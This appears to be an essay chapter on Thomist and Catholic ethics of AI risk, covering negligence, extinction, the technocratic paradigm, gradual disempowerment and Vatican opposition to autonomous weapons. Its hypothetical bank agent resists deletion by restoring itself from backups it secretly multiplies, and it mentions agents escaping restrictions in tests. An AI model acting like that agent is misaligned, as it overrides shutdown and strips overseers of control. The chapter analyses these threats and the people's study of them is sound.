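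Suppose a company releases an AI agent whose behaviour it can't predict. Its managers might say that they could not have foreseen the harm, and they may be right about the particular harm, just as Marta had no idea that her agent would split a €9,000 order in two. But Aquinas doesn't say that a person must know which evils will follow, or be sure that any will. Managers who have read about tests in which similar agents got round their restrictions know, when they release the agent, that many evils may follow.

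Riedener reads the article differently. He takes "foreseen" to mean known with certainty, so human extinction would not strictly be a foreseen effect of developing AI, and Aquinas's rule about rare accidents would seem to excuse the developers. Riedener thinks the rule can't be right, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill a passer-by only 5 per cent of the time. He concludes that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) and that we should now read something like it into his ethics.

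The Latin text counts against this reading, because Aquinas describes a person who thinks that many evils *possunt sequi*, "can follow". Someone who throws stones knowing that people may be walking below is therefore at fault under Aquinas's rule. Riedener's objection still applies to a thrower who never thought about the path, but Aquinas's separate rule about carelessness covers him.

Whether harm is "seldom" also depends on whose act we are judging. If an AI agent does serious damage in one run out of 10,000, a user like Marta will probably never see it happen. A developer whose customers start a million runs a day should expect about a hundred cases a day. This reasoning doesn't extend to human extinction, which can happen only once. A developer's guilt for risking it must therefore rest on what the developer foresaw or on a lack of care.

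### Due care with a system nobody can predict

Aquinas discusses accidental killing in *Homicide*, Question 64 of the second half of the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*. Chance events lie outside anyone's intention, so in themselves they are not sins. But if someone ought to remove a cause of death and doesn't, the death is "in some sense voluntary". He can be guilty of it because he was doing something he shouldn't have been doing, or because he was doing something permissible without enough care. If the act was permissible and he took due care, he is not guilty.

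Aquinas's example of carelessness is Lamech, a figure in Genesis who, in the version Aquinas discusses, mistook a man for an animal and killed him. Aquinas says Lamech did not take enough care to avoid killing someone.

Aquinas doesn't say how much care would be enough for a developer, but Lamech's case suggests a standard. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes should find out what it is, and if he can't, he shouldn't shoot. Applied strictly, this standard would forbid anyone to release an AI agent, since nobody can predict everything an agent will do. It would also forbid every trial of a new drug, since doctors can't fully predict a new drug's effects. Doctors handle that uncertainty by giving small doses to a few volunteers, watching them closely and stopping if something goes wrong.

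So a developer can act carefully without being able to predict a system, provided that mistakes stay small and someone can correct them. Loss of control is particularly serious under Aquinas's rule because a developer who risks it is risking the very conditions that made it reasonable to proceed without full knowledge.

The denial of understanding makes the duty stricter. Since an AI agent, on the Thomist view, lacks the loyalty that keeps a good servant in check, its developers have to supply all the care themselves. The instrument may still fail through its own powers, through a defect, through being left alone or through its user's ignorance, and someone has to think about each of these in advance. (Who answers for a death is an even harder question when the instrument is an autonomous weapon.)

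Developers will say that AI also promises great benefits, such as new medicines. Aquinas allows some weighing of benefits against harms. He says a person may use force that kills an attacker, provided he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic moralists developed this into the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a bad side effect if the person doesn't intend that effect and has a proportionate reason for acting. A developer who could get nearly all the medical benefits from a more limited system would have trouble showing a proportionate reason to build a more powerful one.

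Weiss (2017) reads Aquinas as much stricter, arguing in the context of just war that he forbids causing the death of innocent people in any foreseen or foreseeable way, whether or not anyone intends it. If that is right, developers can't appeal to a system's benefits once deaths are foreseeable. But the rule would be hard to live by, since anyone who builds a motorway can foresee that some people will die on it. A defender of Weiss could reply that the drivers cause those deaths and the builder doesn't. The developer of an autonomous agent would find this harder to argue, because there may be no person operating it.

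### Caution about things that rarely happen

Negligence covers what people ought to guard against, which raises the question of whether they ought to guard against harms that will probably never happen. Aquinas addresses this in his discussion of prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do, and he counts caution among its eight parts. The Notre Dame course notes *Treatise on Prudence* explain that foresight, circumspection and caution belong to the side of prudence that gives commands. A company that commissions a report on the risks of its agent and then releases the agent unchanged has therefore not yet been cautious in Aquinas's sense.

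In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas considers the objection that nobody can take precautions against every possible evil, so a prudent person won't try. He replies that reason can grasp common evils, and that people use caution to avoid them or reduce the damage. Evils that happen rarely and by chance, he says, are infinite in number, so reason can't grasp them and nobody can take precautions against them. But a prudent person can prepare for "all the surprises of chance" and suffer less harm from them.

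A reader could take this as permission to ignore AI catastrophe. Aquinas says in the same question that prudence goes by what happens in most cases, which we learn from experience, and nobody has experienced AI permanently escaping human control. A Thomist might conclude that such an escape is just one of the infinitely many things that could go wrong.

Aquinas sets rare evils aside because there are too many of them to think of. This reason doesn't apply to a danger that people have already described in detail. He seems to assume that the evils we can grasp are the common ones, which is usually true in daily life, but engineers often deal with exceptions. Nuclear meltdowns are rare, but engineers can list the ways one could start and install a second cooling pump. People can likewise describe how an AI agent might copy itself to other servers, and then test whether it can.

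Inexperience is also a weaker excuse than it looks, because another part of prudence is docility, or readiness to learn from others. Aquinas says that no one can consider everything alone, and that even learned people need teaching in some matters. He recommends listening to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say. Pope Leo's remark that experts' concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" fits this advice. But the experts disagree, and their experience of building AI systems may not make them good judges of whether such systems will overpower governments.

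Preparing for surprises is useful even if the sceptics are right about any particular scenario. A hospital's generator works whether a storm or a burst transformer cuts off the electricity. Similarly, a city can keep manual controls for its water supply, a bank can keep records that no AI agent can alter, and Marta can give her agent a spending limit. These measures would also help against hackers and ordinary software faults. However, Aquinas speaks of suffering *less* harm, which assumes that people will survive to recover, so preparation of this kind is no substitute for preventing extinction.

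Expected-value reasoning instead multiplies the number of deaths by their probability, so a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million deaths, and a one-in-8-billion chance counts as one. If we also count the 100 million billion future people in Riedener's hopeful scenario, the one-in-8-billion chance counts as 12.5 million lives lost. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then demand our attention, however weak the evidence for it. A Thomist can refuse, because Aquinas doesn't ask prudent people to guard against every evil that somebody can imagine.

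Aquinas's approach is much less helpful for comparing dangers. Suppose a minister can spend €1 billion on flood defences or on AI safety, and both dangers are real enough to deserve caution. An expected-value calculation gives an answer if we trust the probabilities. Aquinas tells the minister to consult experienced people and compare the means with the circumstances, which is sensible but could support either choice. So his account of caution supports doing something about unlikely but extreme harms once people have good reason to think them possible, but it doesn't show that these harms should come first.

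### Riedener's case for priority

Riedener tries to show that Thomists should put reducing the risk of "non-transitionary anthropogenic extinction" close to first among their priorities. By this he means that humanity dies out as a direct result of its own actions, before any non-human intelligence has taken its place. He leaves aside extinction from natural causes such as volcanoes, long periods of suffering that fall short of extinction, and futures in which another form of intelligence replaces us. He is asking mainly what humanity should do collectively, rather than what each person should do.

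He argues from three Thomist premises, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

The first concerns natural law. Aquinas thinks we can partly discover God's plan for us from our natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate because the duty to continue the species falls on people as a group. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in this duty and permanently lose every other way to flourish, such as friendship and knowledge.

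Riedener next appeals to humility. For Aquinas, pride means aiming at something above what God has assigned to us, and judgement over life and death belongs to God. Riedener argues that if we died out because of a technology we couldn't control, we would have overestimated our mastery of it. Our extinction would also amount to a decision about life and death on an enormous scale, since it would prevent the lives of perhaps millions of billions of people.

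The last premise is about human value. Aquinas holds that human beings are the only bodily creatures who can know the truth about God, and that this makes them images of God. Riedener says a utilitarian sees only a difference of degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world containing one lizard mildly enjoying the sun. For Aquinas, the loss of human beings makes the second world different in kind.

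None of these premises requires adding up the welfare of future people, although their number makes the act of pride larger. Utilitarians weigh reducing the risk against other ways of doing good, such as feeding the hungry, but Riedener treats it as a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, which a person can't discharge by giving generously to the poor. He adds that the duty doesn't weaken with time, since an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone next month. Thomists are also limited in how they may reduce the risk. They would have to refuse to murder an innocent scientist even if it would help, whereas a utilitarian would presumably have to do it.

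He concludes that Thomist Christians have very strong reasons to fund research on these risks and to support political measures against them, even if this considerably reduces what they can spend on traditional charity.

Denying that AI understands makes this argument cover more of the AI problem. Riedener leaves open the case in which intelligent machines replace us, and asks whether the universe might become more valuable if a more perfect form of reason lived in it. For a Thomist, machines without an intellect can't be successors of that kind, so being replaced by them would simply be extinction, and all three premises apply. The argument therefore gives a Thomist who denies that AI understands more reason to worry than it gives someone who thinks that AI does.

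However, the argument barely covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of AI. The premise about humility might apply, but the other two would have much less force, because people would still have children and could still know God.

### How far the duty reaches

Riedener's premise about humility seems to prove less than he wants, because Aquinas describes pride as a desire, and people can cause a disaster without desiring godlike power. A manager who releases an unsafe agent because a competitor is about to release one may be greedy or frightened rather than proud. Riedener quotes Aquinas's view that careless killing is in a sense voluntary. The inference from there to pride is Riedener's own, which he introduces with "I take it", and the charge of negligence doesn't depend on it.

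The claim that the duty is negative is more problematic. It fits the companies that build dangerous systems, because they can stop or build them more safely, and it fits the governments that license those companies. But suppose a parish in Lagos spends €5,000 on a clinic instead of AI safety research. The parish isn't endangering anyone. Giving the money to researchers would be a way of helping, which is a positive duty, so the parish may weigh it against other ways of helping. Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent that creates the risk and must therefore stop creating it. He admits that this collective view is controversial, and he ends by drawing conclusions about how Christians should spend their money.

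A duty that nobody may weigh against charity is also in some tension with his use of double effect, which involves weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. He could answer that we weigh those things to find out whether the technology is permissible, and that if it isn't, no amount of almsgiving makes up for using it. That seems right, but his argument then requires a judgement about how likely the catastrophe is, and he can't avoid making that judgement by calling the duty perfect.

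Another objection is that Christians should care most for the people near them, and Aquinas does say that we should have greater love for those more closely connected to us. In *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, Jakub Synowiec argues that the neighbours whom Christ commands us to love are people we can personally affect. He includes everyone alive today but excludes people in the far future, because we have neither the knowledge nor the power to treat them as neighbours. This would weaken an argument that depended on the next billion years, but it does little to weaken concern about AI, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive.

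Under these objections, only developers and the officials who oversee them have to put the danger first. Other Catholics have a reason to help, but its strength depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether they can do anything useful about it.

### Whether God would let it happen

Some Christians may discount the danger because they believe God will not let humanity destroy itself. Someone who thinks this about AI should think the same about engineered plagues and nuclear war.

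*Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, by a Catholic priest and doctoral student at Durham University, argues that Christians should take self-caused extinction seriously. A former Catholic replied online that Christian doctrine rules it out. Scripture and the creeds give this claim some support, since they seem to require that some people will be left when Christ returns. The creeds say that he will come to judge "the living and the dead", Saint Paul writes of believers who will still be alive on that day, and Christ promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his Church.

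The priest answers by comparing humanity to a young person with a vocation. God wants each of us to be saved, he says, yet we can fail through our own fault, and humanity as a whole might fail too. He also cites early Christian writers who thought human conduct could hasten or delay the end of history. He thinks believers have no grounds to *presume* that Christ would return just in time to make our self-destruction coincide with the end God had planned. His critic objects that the two cases differ, because scripture says some individuals will be lost but never says humanity might die out before Christ returns.

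The critic may have the stronger argument on scripture alone, but the passages he cites fall far short of guaranteeing safety. A few thousand survivors would be enough for Christ to find someone living, and the Church might still exist among them. In Genesis, God preserves humanity through the flood, but only eight people board the ark. Even a Catholic who is certain that God will prevent extinction has no assurance that God will prevent the deaths of several billion people or a permanent loss of control over AI.

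Riedener's more practical reply is that Christians believe God governs everything, including traffic, and still stop at red lights and check their brakes. He adds that the Bible contains many grim visions of the end, including one in which the nations gather for war shortly before the earth and the heavens disappear. Roser, in his own chapter of the book, sees a tension because Christianity encourages believers to give up control and trust God, whereas effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can) want to take control. Riedener finds it hard to see why trust would justify checking the brakes half as often. A Christian can probably do what Roser asks by taking every reasonable precaution and then not worrying about the result.

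One commenter makes a similar point with an everyday example. He was certain he would finish writing his comment, but he still had to keep typing to finish it. Likewise, if God has promised that humanity will survive, he may intend to keep that promise through people who make dangerous technology safe.

Catholics sometimes call it presumption to rely on God while neglecting one's own part, but this is closer to what Aquinas calls tempting God. Strictly, the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* uses "presumption" for mistaken confidence about salvation, such as expecting forgiveness without repentance. Aquinas says that a man who gallops his horse to escape an enemy is using it, but if he gallops for no useful purpose he is merely testing its speed. In the same way, someone who has safe means available and chooses a dangerous course without good reason is testing whether God will rescue him.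 In the Gospels, the devil invites Jesus to jump from the top of the Temple, quoting a psalm in which God promises that angels will catch him. Jesus refuses to jump, though he doesn't dispute the promise.

When the Church faced nuclear weapons, which could kill most of humanity, its leaders did not tell people to leave the matter to God. John XXIII warned in the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963) that a chance event could set off a nuclear war, even if nobody would dare to start one deliberately. Two years later, the Second Vatican Council wrote in *Gaudium et Spes* that without firm agreements humanity might end up with no peace except that of death. The bishops said that providence requires us to free ourselves from war. A Catholic who relies on providence to set aside the danger from AI would have to explain why the same trust didn't justify setting aside the danger of nuclear war.

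## The technocratic paradigm and loss of control by whole societies

John XXIII feared a nuclear war that no government wanted. Later popes have worried more broadly that people can lose control of the technologies they depend on, even when nobody misuses them. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, blamed an outlook he called the technocratic paradigm. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity* quotes a description of this outlook as letting the "logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape decisions. A school has adopted it if it drops every subject that doesn't raise exam results cheaply enough, without asking what its pupils ought to learn.

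### Guardini, Francis and Leo

Francis took much of the idea from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German theologian who wrote *The End of the Modern World* and *Power* after the Second World War. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Downfall and new beginning* describes both books as attempts to make sense of the confusion after the collapse of 1945.

Guardini thought that people's power had grown much faster than their ability to use it responsibly. *Laudato si'*, Francis's (2015) encyclical on the environment, quotes Guardini's remark that contemporary man "has not been trained to use power well". Guardini also noticed that people justify using power by "alleged necessity". For example, a government says it has to build a weapon because its enemy is building one, and nobody feels responsible for the choice.

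In a passage that the Catholic Education Resource Center reproduces, Guardini writes that people will either use their mastery of nature for good or be at an end. He also feared that they might survive as what he called "mass man", which *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*, in The Distributist Review, describes as anonymous and unfree. So he had in mind something like Bostrom's two outcomes, extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, about half a century before Bostrom wrote about them.

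In the third chapter of *Laudato si'*, Francis starts with the attitude of people who treat the world as "something formless, completely open to manipulation". He then argues that the technologies they build aren't neutral, because these products "create a framework which ends up conditioning lifestyles". Cars are a good example. Once the shops have moved out to the motorway, a family that would rather walk has to buy a car, even though the drivers use their cars properly and nobody meant to trap the family.

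Francis says that using technology "as a mere instrument is nowadays inconceivable", because people find it hard to do without technology and even harder to use it without submitting to its "internal logic". A Thomist can't take this logic to be a purpose that machines have, so it has to mean habits and pressures among people. A few paragraphs later, Francis says that we are free to limit and direct technology, and mentions cooperatives of small producers that have adopted less polluting methods. This seems to contradict his earlier claim unless he means that one family can rarely escape the pressure but people acting together sometimes can.

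Francis returned to the technocratic paradigm in 2023 in *Laudate Deum*, a shorter text on the climate. Gascoigne's *Pope Francis' Critique of the 'Technocratic Paradigm'* highlights the text's warning that the paradigm makes it easy to accept "the idea of infinite or unlimited growth". Francis also applied the paradigm to AI in *Laudate Deum*, because he thought AI's promoters start from the notion of a human being without limits.

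Leo XIV made the technocratic paradigm central to *Magnifica Humanitas*. When the Vatican presented the encyclical in May 2026, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said the paradigm "measures human worth by utility" and that overcoming it now requires us to safeguard the human. Su (2026), in *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, cites paragraphs 92 and 93 for Leo's claim that efficiency has become society's ultimate measure of value.

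### Why this goes beyond misuse

Leo writes in paragraph 92 that technology "is not simply a tool", and in paragraph 104 that some systems are not merely tools "to be used well". If that is right, teaching people to use such a system well won't be enough, and someone has to ask whether to build it in that form at all.

Leo has also called AI "above all else a tool", in the remark that Reilly quotes. The two statements are compatible because a tool can also change its users' surroundings, as cars did by changing where shops are built.

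The official Catholic position is therefore broader than the misuse-only view. A defender of that view could answer that the drivers, shopkeepers and town planners are all people, so the danger still comes from those who design, own or use the technology. But then we could no longer use the view to decide whom to stop, because each of these people acted reasonably and correcting any one of them wouldn't bring the shops back.

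The paradigm also extends Aquinas's account of instruments, which is mostly about what users do with their tools, to include how tools affect their users. Su, who is interested in this effect, points out that for Aquinas people acquire virtues by repeated action, and draws the corollary that they lose virtues such as prudence, patience and courage through disuse. A carpenter who uses an axe every day gets better at carpentry, but a manager who lets software make every decision may get worse at deciding, including deciding when to overrule the software.

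### A logic that nobody chose

A society loses control in this sense when its institutions hand their decisions over to a logic that nobody chose or can easily stop.

Suppose two banks in the same region employ loan officers, who visit businesses and decide which ones to lend to. Each bank could replace its officers with software that scores applicants in seconds. The table shows one bank's yearly profit, in millions of euros, for each combination of the two banks' choices.

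| | Other bank keeps its officers | Other bank automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This bank keeps its officers | 10 | 6 |
| This bank automates | 12 | 8 |

Each bank earns €2 million more by automating, whatever the other does, so both automate. Competition then forces them to pass on the savings as lower interest rates, and each earns €8 million instead of €10 million. Many borrowers are better off, but a baker with an irregular income is not, because the software refuses her a loan and the loan officer who knew her business has gone.

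Both boards would have preferred the old arrangement, but neither bank can return to it alone. After five years neither has anyone left who can judge a baker's accounts, and a bank that went back to using officers would have to train them while earning €2 million a year less.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control in much the same way, as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. The banks' position is milder than loss of control as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because parliament could require a human decision on every business loan and both banks would probably comply. It would come closer to that definition if the same thing had happened in most industries, in the ministries that regulate them, and in competing countries.

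### Gradual disempowerment, point by point

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how that could happen. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms need people's work, so they pay them, and they make what those people want to buy. States also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. The paper compares a state that no longer needs its citizens to today's oil states, whose rulers can listen less to their people because they don't depend on taxing them.

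If AI does the work better or more cheaply, this dependence weakens. The paper distinguishes a relative from an absolute loss. In a relative loss, people may live comfortably on dividends or state payments while their influence over the economy shrinks. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

The paper argues that relying on the state to protect people from the economy would move the problem from the economy to the state. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens will depend on the government when it no longer needs them.

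The two accounts compare as follows.

| | Technocratic paradigm | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main cause | People value efficiency, control and profit above everything else | Competition rewards whoever replaces people with AI |
| Role of AI | The latest of many technologies | Essential, because it can replace human thinking as well as labour |
| Who ends up in charge | Usually a few companies and governments | Perhaps nobody, including the owners |
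| What people lose | Freedom, responsibility and a sense of each person's worth | Influence over institutions, and perhaps the means to live |
| Remedy | A change of culture, supported by law | Measurement, limits on AI, international agreements and new research |

The disagreement over causes matters for the two banks. Even directors who were devout Catholics and knew *Laudato si'* well would still have to choose between €6 million and €8 million. If the paper is right, a change of heart at one bank would do little good unless the other bank changed too or a law bound them both. But voters who care only about cheap loans won't ask for such a law, so Francis's cultural explanation still matters. He warns that laws fail where the culture is corrupt, and the paper similarly predicts that companies will find ways around costly limits on AI.

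They also differ in how much they assume about future AI. The paper's argument assumes that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly everything people do, and *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises it partly for this assumption. Francis's account needs no forecast, since he thought in 2015 that people were already living under the technocratic paradigm. That makes his account easier to defend, but it also gives us less reason to expect something as bad as extinction.

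### Whether the owners stay in charge

The most important difference is that, in the popes' account, most people lose control to the owners of AI, who keep it. Francis asks in whose hands technological power will end up and calls it "extremely risky" for a small part of humanity to have it. According to First Things, Leo writes that the highest level of power today is "not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors".

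*Gradual Disempowerment* takes that danger seriously but argues that the owners may lose control as well, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise it. One of the banks might, for example, extend its software from loans to branch closures, then to investments, and finally to drafting the board's papers. The shareholders would still own the bank, and the directors would still vote, but on options that the software had prepared and that they couldn't assess. After overruling it once and losing €30 million, the directors would approve whatever it recommended.

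The paper supports this with an example from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital doesn't guarantee power in a period of rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, which makes the example weaker than it looks. Nobody has yet seen owners as a class lose power to software. Although power is already visibly concentrated in a few companies, the claim that their owners will lose it is still a forecast.

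Guardini's side of the Catholic tradition is closer to the forecast. Francis quotes him as saying that technology moves forward "neither for profit nor for the well-being of the human race". If technology doesn't even serve profit, its owners may have no more control over it than their customers do. Francis doesn't reconcile this with his remarks about powerful groups. Both could be true at different times, with a few people in charge at first and nobody later.

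Whether a few owners remain in charge affects which remedies would work. If they do, a government can regulate them, tax them or break up their companies. If they don't, giving every citizen a share in the bank would spread the dividends more fairly but wouldn't change the bank's decisions.

### Two tests

The concept of the technocratic paradigm applies well to the banks' credit decisions. Someone who has learned it will ask what the software measures, who chose that measure, who can explain the refusal to the baker, and whether anyone at the bank could still judge her case. Francis says that decisions which seem "purely instrumental" are in fact decisions about the kind of society we want, and automating loans is one of them. An engineer testing the software might find no faults, because it predicts repayment accurately, obeys its instructions and stops when told to. *Gradual Disempowerment*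 similarly warns that every AI system could do what its operators ask while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

Now suppose the bank gives an AI agent charge of its computers and tells it to keep them running. The agent treats its own removal as a fault. When staff delete it, a copy restores it from a backup, and when they delete the backups, they find it has made others. The directors, the customers, the regulator and the rival bank all want it gone. None of them is putting efficiency or profit first any more, and the agent would keep running even if they all adopted Guardini's view of power.

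The paradigm can explain part of this case, since a love of efficiency may have led the bank to give the agent so much access. But it can't explain why the agent restores itself, or show how to build one that doesn't. For that we need the account of optimisation, in which plans that prevent a halt can score higher than plans that allow one. Someone with only Francis's concept would look for the company that profits from the agent, and there isn't one. The July attack on Hugging Face was a little like this, since it didn't benefit OpenAI.

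The technocratic paradigm wouldn't teach a reader who had never heard of AI agents that resist their owners to look for them. Leo does leave room for such agents, since he allows in paragraph 104 for systems that are more than tools to be used well, and admits in paragraph 98 how little is known about AI's inner workings.

### Power and races

Critics say Leo's approach turns every danger from AI into a question about human power. First Things complains that the encyclical dwells on poorly paid data labellers, prejudice in AI models and data "colonialism", and suggests that the drafters were stuck thinking in terms of oppressors and victims. In its view, they avoided something new, a machine "more capable of manipulating us than flesh and blood ever could be". Su reports a related complaint from Yuval Levin, who finds Leo's definition of AI too narrow and dismissive to account for how much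 AI could change the world.

The charge in First Things comes from a Catholic writer who agrees that AI doesn't understand. The writer quotes paragraph 99 in full, praises it, and wishes Leo had stated it even more firmly. But the writer also fears what machines can do to us, and thinks Leo missed this danger because of the drafters' social-justice categories and his own attachment to dialogue, not because he denies that AI understands.

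Sympathetic readers give the critics some support. InfoVaticana's *Magnificent Humanitas* (2026) sums up the encyclical's position as "the main problem is not the machine, but the technocratic paradigm". Crisis Magazine's *The Pope Against Technocracy* mentions the fear that a superintelligence might treat humanity as an obstacle, but says Leo has a different, more immediate concern, the slow reorganisation of civilisation to benefit corporate and state power.

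The best reply is that struggles for power are one cause of losing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that give it up, and that states that rely on people for their defence will fall behind those that rely on AI. The same pressure could have produced the bank's runaway agent. Perhaps the engineers asked for six months of tests and got three weeks because the other bank had just announced its own agent. Su explains that when Leo calls on us to "disarm" AI, he is asking people to give up the drive for commercial and geopolitical domination. That would also mean giving up the races this drive produces. Guardini's phrase "alleged necessity" describes well what people in such a race tell themselves.

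This answers the claim that a concern with human power is beside the point, but it doesn't show that the concern is enough. A race explains why people take a risk, but they could run the same risk through ignorance or bad luck. The critics are right to worry that someone who thinks AI is dangerous only because greedy or ambitious people control it may conclude that it would be safe in better hands, such as a public laboratory or a Catholic university. That would be a mistake, because the agent would restore itself from its backups there too.

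## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

The Vatican has dealt most directly with machines that act by themselves in its campaign against autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes these as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". For example, an army might send a drone to search a valley and attack anyone it classifies as an enemy soldier, without a person's approval. Vatican diplomats say such weapons are unacceptable because no machine can judge whether someone should die. Like Searle, they start from what machines lack, but this makes them more worried rather than less.

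### From drones to a proposed ban

The Holy See, the pope's government, sends diplomats to the UN talks in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as land mines. Its representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, brought up autonomous weapons at the November 2013 meeting. *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (Tomasi, 2013) mostly discusses remotely piloted drones, but it begins with the inability of automated systems to make moral judgements over life and death. According to Just Security (2013), the states at that meeting agreed to hold expert talks on autonomy.

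Tomasi told the experts' meeting in May 2014 that well-programmed machines could not truly replace people in decisions over life and death (Vatican Radio, *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). He wanted "meaningful human intervention" in every such decision.

A year later, in an address that Vatican Radio (2015) published in full, he said that the Holy See objected less to autonomy itself than to lethal capacity combined with "the possibility of loss of their effective control". He argued that nobody should use an armed robot without an assurance that it will never do anything its user has forbidden, and that nobody can give this assurance for a complex program. He cited bugs, hacking and the logical limits of algorithms. By logical limits he probably meant the theorem that no general method can work out in advance what every possible program will do. Engineers can still prove things about particular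 programs.

His successor, Ivan Jurkovič, warned against letting autonomous systems manage questions about human lives "rigidly or randomly" (The Catholic Register, 2018). By December 2021 the Holy See was asking for a binding treaty and complaining of minimal progress (Zengarini, 2021, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*).

In June 2024, Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked them to ban autonomous weapons. In August the Holy See repeated its call for a moratorium, as National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reports. Its representative, Ettore Balestrero, also distinguished a choice from a decision, according to *Holy See*, a report from the bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW). Francis had explained at the G7 that a machine can choose, by using a rule or statistics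 to pick an option, but only a person can decide. The distinction lets the Vatican say that AI makes choices without crediting it with a will.

### Leo's appeal and what Geneva decided

When Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, he warned of weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", as quoted in JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*. St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be ‘disarmed’ for humanity’s sake* (2026) reports that he had heard this from "very troubling voices" in his talks with industry leaders.

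On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV asked the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. UNN's *Machines are tools* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Machines are tools, not persons." He also opposed giving AI systems legal personality. He said this would hide human responsibility and leave people who had suffered harm to confront a faceless entity, as El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026) reports in Spanish.

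The conference opened on 16 November. In a paper dated 19 November, the Holy See again asked for a binding agreement and for a moratorium on development in the meantime, according to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*. It got neither. Early on 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

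Earlier drafts had been stronger. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. He works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he describes the successive drafts in detail. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a non-binding resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025, according to *Машини* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Главком.

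### The argument against delegating

In its November paper, the Holy See says that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "recognizing others as people". The full argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Deciding to kill someone requires a moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement requires a conscience and the ability to recognise the other as a person.
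3. Machines have neither.
4. So machines can't make the judgement that killing requires.
5. So nobody may delegate a decision to kill to a machine.

The last step assumes that people may hand over a grave decision only to someone or something able to make it properly. That seems right. A judge who can't decide on a prison sentence shouldn't toss a coin, even if the coin happens to give the sentence he would have chosen.

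The Holy See wants every attack to leave open the possibility of sparing an enemy who may lawfully be killed. This responds to a possible objection to the first premise, that because the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, nothing remains to judge once software has correctly identified one. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concedes that the law never requires anyone to spare a legitimate target. But a sentry who finds an enemy conscript asleep beside the road may still let him live. *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a Catholic foundation's collection that Mauri dates to 2017, makes a similar demand of human soldiers, who "should never simply be executors".

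The second premise is partly Thomist. For Aquinas, conscience is the act of applying what we know to what we do, so it belongs to the intellect. In 2015 Tomasi also cited Aristotle and Aquinas on prudence, which applies universal knowledge to particular cases. A Thomist who denies that machines have an intellect must also deny that they have conscience or prudence. Tomasi took the demand to recognise the other as a person, however, from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that meeting another person's face awakens our sense of responsibility.

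The denial of understanding therefore supports the third premise, which the argument needs. Someone who thinks a future AI might really understand what it does has a weaker objection, because such a machine might acquire a conscience too. Mauri draws a similar contrast with critics who oppose autonomous weapons because today's software can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Better software would remove their objection but not the Holy See's. Here the denial makes Catholics *more* cautious about autonomous systems than many people who reject it.

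Denying that AI understands doesn't necessarily make Catholic thinkers worry about losing control of it. The drone in the valley may carry out exactly the attacks its owners wanted. The Vatican would still condemn the attacks, but someone who worries only about misuse could condemn them too, since people chose to use the weapon.

### If the machine made fewer mistakes

Supporters think autonomous weapons could make war more humane, because human soldiers panic, get tired and take revenge. If human crews would kill 60 civilians in 1,000 attacks and drones acting alone would kill 20, banning the drones would lead to 40 more civilian deaths.

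Tomasi considered this possibility in 2014 and said that even software able to comply with the law of war would not be enough, because no human would be meaningfully involved. A Catholic can add that we may not use wrong means even to save lives. But this assumes that delegating the decision is wrong in itself, which is the point in dispute, and the 40 civilians might reasonably care more about surviving than about who decides. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, objects to talk of "acceptable risk" and calls the matter a moral line. It states the Vatican's position forcefully but gives the 40 civilians no reason to accept it.

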